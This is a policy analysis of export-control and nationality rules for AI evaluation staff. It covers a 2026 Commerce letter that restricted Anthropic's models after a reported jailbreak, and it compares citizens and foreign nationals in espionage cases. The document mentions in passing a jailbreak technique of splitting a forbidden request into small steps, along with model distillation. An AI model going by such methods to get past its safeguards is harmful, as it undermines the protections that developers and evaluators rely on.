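Britain has no deemed-export rule. Under the Export Control Act 2002 and its regulations, controlled technology needs a licence when it leaves the country, whether in a suitcase or by email. A UK AISI employee could hand a controlled report to an Indian colleague at the next desk without an export licence, but might need one to email it to a British colleague working from Dubai. The main exception is that British law also controls transfers inside the country if the sender knows the information is for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

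The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation similarly controls what crosses the Union's outer border. It also covers some technical help that people in the EU give to temporary visitors who live outside it, if the help is for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. That rule depends on where the visitor lives, regardless of nationality.

Both systems exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define more narrowly than American law defines fundamental research. To qualify, research must aim mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, not at a practical purpose. A study of whether a model can help someone make a toxin has a clearly practical purpose, so a European evaluator probably could not rely on this exemption. An American evaluator might be able to rely on the fundamental research exclusion if the study were meant for publication.

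Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the Foreign Office runs, requires many foreign postgraduate students and researchers to get a certificate before they apply for a visa to study or do research in listed subjects. These include parts of physics, engineering, biology and computing. The scheme began in 2007 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The government widened it to advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and to researchers in 2021. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Singapore are exempt. Other applicants submit details of their studies, employment and planned research, and normally wait four to six weeks.

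Nationality determines who must apply to ATAS, but officials judge each applicant individually, so the scheme is closer to vetting than to a bar. The assessment happens once, before the person arrives. The American rule applies throughout a person's career and must be applied again to every new item, unless the person becomes a permanent resident.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

Until 2025, export controls affected AI mainly through chips. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended them to the models themselves. Besides limiting chip sales, the rule created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. It did not cover open-weight models.

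A threshold of this kind is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it bought, but it measures danger only indirectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also put some duties on companies that rent out computers. A cloud provider was to treat it as a warning sign if a customer headquartered in certain countries wanted help training a model above the threshold.

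Many of the people who handle weights in American laboratories have foreign passports. Under the new entry, a company could have been making a deemed export each time one of them opened a file of weights. BIS exempted some foreign employees from the licence requirement because it thought the main danger was copies going to foreign companies and governments, and it did not want American developers to lose their staff.

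Companies never had to comply with the rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 but had a general compliance date of 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, according to the update in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In June 2026, the entry for model weights was therefore still in the regulations, but the government had said it would not enforce it.

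### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. A few days later, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that officials heard this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

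On Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals on its own staff. That evening Anthropic issued its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The letter was not public until Bloomberg published it four days later.

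Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a new licence requirement on one company, privately and with immediate effect. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this letter as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

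Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

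The government gave its reasons mostly afterwards and in pieces. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises this account, in which the letter was a reluctant last resort. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said such evaluation was the job of CAISI (now CAISSI). He also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, since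 such a review is not required for a letter of this kind.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read software and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, nobody could release one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set up by Congress.

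Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly less favorable account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, Fable had found a flaw and also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. However, every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stands to benefit from this result, but it named the models it used, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the claim. It is hard to see how a technique that gets no more from Fable than from Haiku could justify a worldwide ban. Sacks's more alarming description may rest on information the government has not made public.

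Some critics thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who notes that the company had long described its product as too dangerous for wide release. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would ban Britons from American models. Ball's objection is more useful for judging nationality rules. The worry was that somebody might use a jailbroken model to break into computers, and an American criminal could do that as well as a foreign one. A bar on foreign nationals would have left Fable's safeguards unchanged for everyone else.

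### Is access to a model an export?

The law firm and the academic commentators agree that the letter was novel, mainly because it treated chatting with a model as receiving it. It did so even though Fable's users never see its weights or source code.

Mayer Brown cites three published BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the view that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Industry has relied on them since, and they were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. The House seems to have shared the bureau's view, since there would have been little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

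Commerce's best counter-argument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. A user who can extract a model's abilities this way has arguably received more than a few replies. But according to Harvard Law Review, the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though skilled people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the chance of laborious copying probably should not make access through a chat window a release.

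Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that might work better for the government. Some of a model's replies could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information necessary to build a listed cyber tool. The user plainly receives those replies, so nobody would have to argue about whether a release occurred. But the June letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled output, so this theory does not fit what Commerce did.

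The military intelligence justification is also awkward. Mythos's capabilities gave real cause for concern, but the regulation covers particular countries, and using it to require a licence for a Canadian or Japanese user has no precedent, according to Mayer Brown. A letter limited to the countries the regulation names would have been much easier to justify.

The government's position is stronger for weights, because weights are the technology itself and anyone who opens the file has received it. A control on weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that some of those staff were probably needed to repair the safeguards.

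### The shutdown and its reversal

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so on the evening of 12 June it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that blocking foreign users' logins would not have been enough, because many firms build a model into their own software and a foreign employee may use it there without knowing.

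The shutdown also cut off parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) from Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people. The agency's red teams, which try to break into its own networks to find weaknesses, had been using the model through Project Glasswing. A US official told *The Economist*'s defence editor that their authority to use it had come through that programme. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. The NSA's reliance on American staff did not protect its access, because the developer could not separate them from other users.

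UK AISI lost access midway through its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and allied governments took note. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the release. CAISI seems to have kept some access or regained it quickly, since Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's evaluators rated the safeguards more highly than their department had on 12 June.

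Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June, which applied only to Mythos 5. It lifted the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A listed bank's foreign staff could now use Mythos, but an allied country's foreign ministry could not. Commerce had moved from judging people by nationality to judging their employers, and left those employers to supervise their staff. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed, and called this a short-term step.

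On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, quicker warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Those promises are formally voluntary, but Kessler told the committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

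Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in California that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers in Canada, who fell under the ban. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Legion argues that the government exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The government restored Legion's access eight days after the suit without conceding either point. Evaluation teams should therefore assume that BIS could send such a letter again.

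### Rules since June

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its next AI rule in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French firm does not trigger it.

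The same rule formally rescinded the 2025 framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this removed the control list's entry for model weights. Since then, the list has had no entry specifically for AI models.

Kessler expects the government to make more rules on the release of frontier models. Mayer Brown mentions that BIS could put models above some technical threshold in a holding category on the control list (0Y521) until it settled on a permanent entry. Everyone would then at least get the same information at the same time. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the summer, and it will lapse with the other pending bills on 3 January unless the Senate passes it first. If it became law, BIS could regulate remote use of whatever it already controls, and the argument about chat windows would be much weaker.

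### Four things an evaluator might share

Suppose an evaluator at a company in Washington is testing an American model for CAISSI with a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The table shows the rules that would likely apply in December 2026 to what she shares with that colleague, assuming no special letter is in force. It compares them with the likely rules for a UK AISI evaluator who shares the same things with an Indian colleague in London.

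| What she shares | In Washington | In London |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No licence | No licence |
| Unreleased weights | Probably a deemed export to India, but normally no licence, because no entry covers them | No British licence; American law may still apply |
| Chat access to an unreleased model | Not an export on BIS's published opinions | No British licence; a letter like June's would stop it |
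| A report on how the safeguards fail | Depends on what is in it | No British licence unless she sends it abroad |

Export law generally doesn't restrict sharing published weights with a foreign colleague, because anyone can download them. Since November, it has usually allowed sharing unreleased weights too, even though the colleague receives the technology itself and the danger might suggest a ban. The company's contract with the developer, its security rules and its limits on who can open the file now provide most of the protection. A new control-list entry or an "is informed" letter could quickly change what the law allows, and the rules are already different for a colleague from an embargoed country.

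Chat access is the most common thing an evaluator shares, and its legal status is the least settled. The sensible course is to rely on the published opinions and the lifting of the June controls, while keeping a record of which accounts belong to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality and had to cut off everyone, but a thirty-person evaluation team could separate its accounts in an afternoon, and its American members could keep working. Refusing to hire foreigners to avoid the problem, by contrast, can bring penalties under anti-discrimination law.

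The report needs the closest reading because its appendix may contain controlled technology. A general description of a jailbreak, such as the fact that a model complies when someone splits a forbidden request into small steps, probably matches no entry on the control list. But existing entries cover some technology for intrusion software and for producing dangerous pathogens, and if the appendix reproduces the model's best answers on those subjects, sharing it could be a deemed export of the answers. BIS makes an exception for people who share software flaws to get them fixed, but it would not cover the biology. The evaluator can usually solve the problem by moving the dangerous transcripts into a separate file and giving her colleague the rest. If she intends to publish the report without restrictions, the exclusions described above will probably cover it too, though a careful institute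 would never publish the separate file.

In London, British law lets the second evaluator share all four items with the Indian colleague. But American controls still apply to American technology abroad. If the weights came from an American developer and BIS controlled them, giving them to the Indian colleague would count as a re-export to India, even though both work for the British government. BIS allows some re-exports to a foreign organisation's regular employees, subject to conditions. Under a letter like the one of 12 June, the British evaluator would also be a foreign national, and neither could log in.

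## How much theft and spying a nationality rule would prevent

A nationality rule prevents a theft only if the foreign national it excludes would have stolen something and the citizen hired instead does not. Public records contain many thefts by both foreign nationals and citizens. The useful evidence comes from companies, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, and none of the cases below took place at a government AI evaluation body. UK AISI and CAISI are only about three years old and have small staffs, so even a spotless record there would prove little.

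### The best case for a restriction

A foreign government can pressure someone abroad through relatives back home. In 2017 people acting for Beijing flew an 82-year-old man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son, whom China wanted to prosecute, to return. China could use similar pressure to get secrets from a loyal engineer with parents in Wuhan, and an earlier background check would have found nothing wrong with the engineer. An American without family in China is much harder to pressure this way.

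Some states also legally require their citizens to help them. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The law may matter less than it seems, because a government willing to threaten someone's parents can pressure them without it. Still, a Chinese citizen who refuses a request risks breaking the law of a country they may want to return to.

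The remaining difficulty is that investigators cannot get reliable records from some countries, and a visa does not make up for missing records. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How hostile nations use US legal residency to spy* argues that American immigration officers look for criminals and fraudsters more than for spies. It adds that some immigrants turn to spying only after they arrive, too late for a visa check to catch them.

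Supporters can also point to the share of cases linked to China. According to the Justice Department's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), about 80 per cent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026).

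These arguments apply to a handful of hostile states and give no reason to exclude a Canadian. They also apply to many naturalised citizens, whose parents may still live in those states. China cancels the citizenship of people who naturalise elsewhere, so its intelligence law no longer binds a new American as a citizen, but Chinese police can still visit the person's family. A residence requirement addresses the problem of records more directly than a nationality restriction does.

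*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 American citizens for a research centre of the US Defense Department, gives some evidence on how often coercion works. Coercion played a part for seven of the 68 people who began spying between 1947 and 1979, but for only two in the later groups, and it was not the main motive for either of them. Herbig's explanation is that the Iron Curtain no longer trapped people's relatives and the threat of exposing someone as gay lost its force. The study covered only citizens, so it cannot rule out much heavier pressure on foreign nationals.

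### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors put the total at more than 500 files by May 2023, and at more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large models. In 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

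According to the 2024 indictment, Google was slow to notice because Ding pasted text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes into PDF files before uploading them. Google detected another upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Later that month the company learned that he had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched its records and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China.

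In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

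A citizenship rule at Google would have excluded Ding, along with every other foreign engineer the company employed. Vetting in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since the thefts began three years later. Another check in 2022 or 2023 might have found the Chinese job offer or the new company. Closer monitoring had the best chance of catching him, because the evidence was already in Google's records and the company found it as soon as it had a reason to look.

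The judge found that Ding stole to start a business, as some Americans do, so he was also a poor example of a state agent.

### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons and also does a lot of open science. In 2022 the security company Strider Technologies reported that at least 162 scientists who had worked there between 1987 and 2021 had returned to China and joined research programmes there. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese government talent programmes, which offer money and laboratories to researchers who move to China. Strider linked some of the 162 to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

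Strider, which sells this kind of analysis, did not show that the scientists had taken documents. They had taken their expertise home, which is usually legal. Most were visitors, students or postdoctoral researchers, and a citizenship rule would presumably have excluded most of the group. But at least one had held the Energy Department's highest clearance and was presumably a citizen, so the rule would have admitted that person. Monitoring could not have prevented any of this, because the scientists did not need to copy files.

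Turab Lookman, an American citizen on the laboratory's staff, faced charges over the talent programmes. He lied during vetting when a counterintelligence officer asked whether he had applied to one. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets, and in 2020 a judge gave him five years' probation and a $75,000 fine.

The worst losses of secrets from Los Alamos came in 1944 and 1945, when Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall separately gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb. Fuchs was a German refugee who had become a British citizen and came with the British team. Hall was born in New York. American codebreakers exposed both after the war by reading old Soviet cables. A rule admitting only American and British citizens would have let both men in.

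### Citizens who passed the checks

The table lists Ding, one other foreign national, and six citizens with access to secrets. Herbig describes Montes, Myers and Bishop in detail. The cases were chosen to show how different safeguards fail, so their proportions are not evidence of how common each kind of thief is.

| Who, and what they took | Citizenship and clearance | How it came to light | Would a citizenship rule have stopped it? | Would vetting? | Would monitoring or technical limits? |
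|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding: Google's AI infrastructure secrets, 2022–23 | Chinese; none | Google searched its logs after learning of his company | Yes | Unlikely at hiring | Yes, with an earlier search |
| Hongjin Tan: battery research from the oil company Phillips 66, 2018 | Chinese, with US permanent residence; none | The company checked his computer use when he resigned | Yes | Unlikely | Probably |
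| Ana Montes: US defence intelligence for Cuba, 1985–2001 | American; Top Secret | A colleague's suspicion, then an FBI inquiry | No | It failed; she passed a polygraph | Little; she memorised documents |
| Walter Kendall Myers: State Department secrets for Cuba, until 2007 | American; Top Secret | An FBI agent posing as a Cuban | No | Perhaps; he had visited Cuba before he joined | Little; he memorised or took notes |
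| Benjamin Bishop: US military plans given to a Chinese girlfriend, 2011–13 | American; Top Secret | An FBI inquiry and a search of his home | No | Only if someone had checked the false name he gave for her | Partly; he took papers home |
| Edward Snowden: National Security Agency files for journalists, 2013 | American; Top Secret | He named himself | No | It failed | Probably; he copied in bulk |
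| Jack Teixeira: intelligence reports posted to an online chat group, 2022–23 | American; Top Secret | Journalists and the FBI traced the posts | No | Perhaps; his school had suspended him over violent remarks | Yes; supervisors had twice warned him |
| Hasaan Arshad: files from GCHQ, 2022 | British; vetted for a student placement | Police arrested him within weeks | No | Unlikely | Yes; he plugged a phone into a secure computer |

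Montes and Myers are the hardest cases for technical limits because they memorized secrets, and no system can detect what a person remembers. Montes had also been trained in Cuba to beat a lie detector. An AI evaluator who learned how a company protects its models could similarly pass that on from memory, without copying anything.

Arshad's case is probably the closest to the daily work of an evaluation institute. He was a computer science student on a technical placement who carried a work phone into a secure area, moved top-secret files onto it and took them home. He said he had acted out of curiosity. The agency had vetted him, and a nationality rule would not have excluded him because he was British, but a blocked port would have stopped him.

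Tan was a permanent resident, so the deemed-export rule would not have stopped him, though CAISSI's citizenship rule would have.

Foreign intelligence services know that citizens hold most of the access. In October 2026 a court sentenced two men linked to Chinese intelligence to 30 months each for trying to recruit American military personnel (EconoTimes, *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case*). Prosecutors had earlier closed websites that posed as consulting firms and offered paid research to people with national security expertise, including current and former federal employees (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). In September another court sentenced an American citizen to two years for working for China's Ministry of State Security (McClallen, 2026, *American Citizen Sentenced to Two Years for Spying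 on U.S. for China*). A bar on foreign staff would probably lead these services to approach citizens more often.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage linked to China. It also aimed to counter what it called non-traditional collectors, such as researchers in universities and laboratories who might pass technology to China. In practice, prosecutors charged many academics with not disclosing Chinese posts and money to their universities or grant agencies.

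The initiative did catch thieves and spies. Tan pleaded guilty and received two years in prison. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. American agents lured him to Belgium, which extradited him to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years.

The cases against academics went much worse. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a naturalised American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee. In 2024 an appeals court threw out the last conviction of Feng Tao, a Chinese citizen at the University of Kansas. Freedom House cites Chen and Tao as examples of prosecutions that failed for lack of evidence. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist born in the United States, was the best-known academic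 to lose at trial. A jury found that he had lied about his Chinese ties and broken tax law, and he served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. The government did not accuse any of these four of stealing secrets. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) found that some guilty verdicts were for clear espionage and others were for what looked like minor administrative lapses.

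In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao had built from the Justice Department's announcements and court records. It covered 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants.

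Most of the remaining three-quarters had not been found innocent. Many defendants lived in China, where American courts could not reach them, and other cases were still open. The department never defined what made something a China Initiative case, and it removed some cases from its list after the reporters asked about them. The database also contains no cases linked to other countries. It is good evidence of how prosecutors used the label, but it cannot show whether Chinese researchers steal more often than anyone else.

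The department closed the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. By then some scientists of Chinese origin had decided to leave the United States.

Scrutiny has since risen again. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". Samson (2026) reports in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* that most of the new investigations had not led to charges.

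### What counts of spies can show

An official judging a nationality rule would want to know how often foreign nationals steal secrets compared with citizens in similar jobs. No public dataset shows this. Existing datasets count different people in different ways, and some of their flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions.

Herbig's study comes closest to covering people like the staff of a government institute. It draws on press reports, books and court papers about 209 people who committed espionage or a related offence, or left clear evidence that they had tried to, and compares them by when they began. Among the 67 who started between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a security clearance at the time. Money was a motive for 28 per cent and divided loyalties for 22 per cent. Sixty per cent had volunteered without being recruited, which weakens the common picture of a foreign service cornering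 an innocent employee.

Twenty-three of those 67 were naturalised citizens, though naturalised people made up only about one in twenty American citizens during the period. All 23 would pass a citizenship rule. Herbig also found foreign business or professional connections among 19 of the 44 native-born. A background check covering such ties will therefore find people whom a citizenship rule would allow.

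The study leaves out foreign nationals, so it cannot compare them with citizens. It also doesn't count everyone who had access, but outside figures allow a rough estimate of the rate. About four million Americans held clearances in the mid-2010s, and 37 cleared spies over 26 years is about 1.4 a year, or roughly one a year for every three million clearance holders. That rate includes only spies who were caught. Ben-Ami Kadish, an army engineer who let an Israeli handler photograph secret documents in his basement, stopped spying in 1985, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2008.

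*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counts 1,485 identified spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. The yearly chance that a person was an identified spy was about 1 in 2.2 million for the foreign-born and 1 in 13.1 million for the native-born, a roughly sixfold difference. For people born in China, the chance was 1 in 404,000, about 32 times the native-born rate.

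Supporters of nationality rules could fairly cite those ratios, but the ratios need several corrections. The study records birthplace, so a naturalised American counts as foreign-born. More than half of the spies, 815 of them, had broken the Arms Export Control Act, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. An AI institute can learn little about its applicants from people who smuggle rifles to cartels. Nowrasteh included these cases because he preferred to count too many spies rather than too few, and he notes that they may distort the figures by country.

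Another choice makes foreigners look safer than they are. Nowrasteh divided the number of foreign-born spies by the foreign-born population plus everyone who arrived on a temporary visa. With 890 spies, a yearly chance of 1 in 2.2 million implies almost two billion person-years, or about 65 million people a year, roughly twice the average foreign-born population of the period. The rest are presumably tourists and other visitors, few of whom had access to secrets. Without them, the yearly chance for foreign-born residents could be nearer 1 in 1.1 million, and the ratio nearer twelve.

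Uneven policing has the opposite effect, because investigators will identify more spies in a group they watch more closely, even if it contains no more of them. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), produced with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, offers the best evidence of this. It examined 276 people charged under the Act between 1996 and 2020. Among defendants with Western names, 11 per cent were never convicted or pleaded guilty only to lesser offences such as false statements, compared with 26 per cent of those with Asian names. Prosecutors seem to have charged defendants with Asian names on weaker evidence.

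Kim calls the defendants whose cases did not hold up falsely accused, which goes too far, since a case can collapse because a witness is abroad or the evidence is classified. Kim also had to infer ethnicity from names, and assumed that defendants were American unless prosecutors identified them as foreign. Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how much weak charges matter. Counting only the cases that held up leaves 74 per cent of the Asian-named defendants and 89 per cent of the others, which would reduce a sixfold difference between the groups to fivefold. Weak charges alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Court records also omit thieves whom nobody investigated.

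Kim also found that 42 per cent of defendants allegedly stole for American people or companies, and 46 per cent for someone in China. An evaluator trusted with a developer's secrets may therefore find a job offer from an American rival as tempting as an approach from Beijing.

The newest dataset, which measures ties to organisations, comes from *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science* by Xueying Han, published in October 2026 by Digital Science, a company that sells research-security tools. Han compared author affiliations on more than three million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged federal funding with government lists of restricted entities, organisations with which dealings are limited or banned. Of the researchers who had been affiliated with both a restricted entity and an American institution, 14,549 (48.2 per cent) had held the American post for two years or less,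 which implies that about 30,000 had both affiliations.

Han is concerned that disclosure rules may miss a visitor's earlier post because the host university becomes the official affiliation. The finding supports a residence requirement or a question about past employers more than a nationality restriction, since an Australian who worked at a listed Chinese university has the tie and a Chinese graduate of a Dutch university may not. It also doesn't measure how much anyone stole. A listed affiliation is a reason to ask questions, and only 2 per cent of researchers held an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year. The share of federally supported papers with such a tie fell by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2025.

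### Calculating the gain

Suppose that foreign nationals hold n posts at an institute, and that each has a chance p_f of committing a theft in a given year. The institute should expect n × p_f thefts a year from those posts. If it replaces these people with citizens, whose yearly chance is p_c, it should expect n × p_c. The rule therefore prevents

n × p_f − n × p_c = n × (p_f − p_c)

thefts a year. Counting all n × p_f thefts as prevented would assume that the new citizens never steal. That would be correct only if the institute left the posts empty, in which case nobody would run the tests. Both chances should describe people who have passed the institute's vetting and work under its technical limits, so better vetting of everyone shrinks the gain from a nationality rule.

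Nobody knows p_f or p_c for AI evaluators, so the figures below are assumptions. The institute has 100 technical staff, 30 of them foreign nationals. On the low assumption, a citizen has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing in a given year. That is about thirty times the rate of identified spying among clearance holders worked out above, to allow for undetected cases and the appeal of unreleased models. On the high assumption, the chance is 1 in 1,000. If that rate held for all four million Americans with clearances, 4,000 would steal secrets every year, so it is probably too high for an ordinary government post, but it might suit a small team that several foreign services were targeting.

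The rows differ in how many times more likely a foreign national is to steal than a citizen. The ratios of 6 and 32 are Cato's figures for all foreign-born people and for people born in China. The ratio of 2 represents a group with only slightly more risk, such as citizens of allied countries.

| Foreign nationals' risk, compared with citizens' | Years for the rule to prevent one theft, low assumption | Years for the rule to prevent one theft, high assumption | Share of the institute's thefts prevented |
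|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3,300 | 33 | 23% |
| 6 times | 670 | 7 | 60% |
| 32 times | 110 | 1 | 90% |

In the middle row on the high assumption, for example, the gain is 30 × (0.006 − 0.001) = 0.15 thefts a year, or about one every seven years. The mistaken formula would give 0.18, and in the top row it would give twice the correct figure.

The low and high columns differ by a factor of 100, so we cannot tell from the data whether a citizenship rule would prevent one theft in a director's career or one in a thousand years. The last column varies less because it depends only on the ratio and the share of foreign staff, and it allows a comparison with other tools. If foreign nationals are six times as likely as citizens to steal, technical limits that stopped 60 per cent of all thefts would prevent as many as excluding all 30 foreign nationals. If they are twice as likely, limits that stopped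 a quarter of thefts would prevent more than the rule.

A broad rule also mostly excludes people whose exclusion would prevent little theft. Suppose that three of the 30 come from a hostile state and are 32 times as likely to steal as a citizen, and that the other 27 come from allied countries and are twice as likely. On the high assumption, excluding the three prevents 0.093 thefts a year, and excluding the 27 prevents 0.027. More than three-quarters of the benefit therefore comes from excluding a tenth of the people. If the ratio of 32 is roughly right, it supports strict checks on a few nationalities much more strongly than it supports CAISSI's rule.

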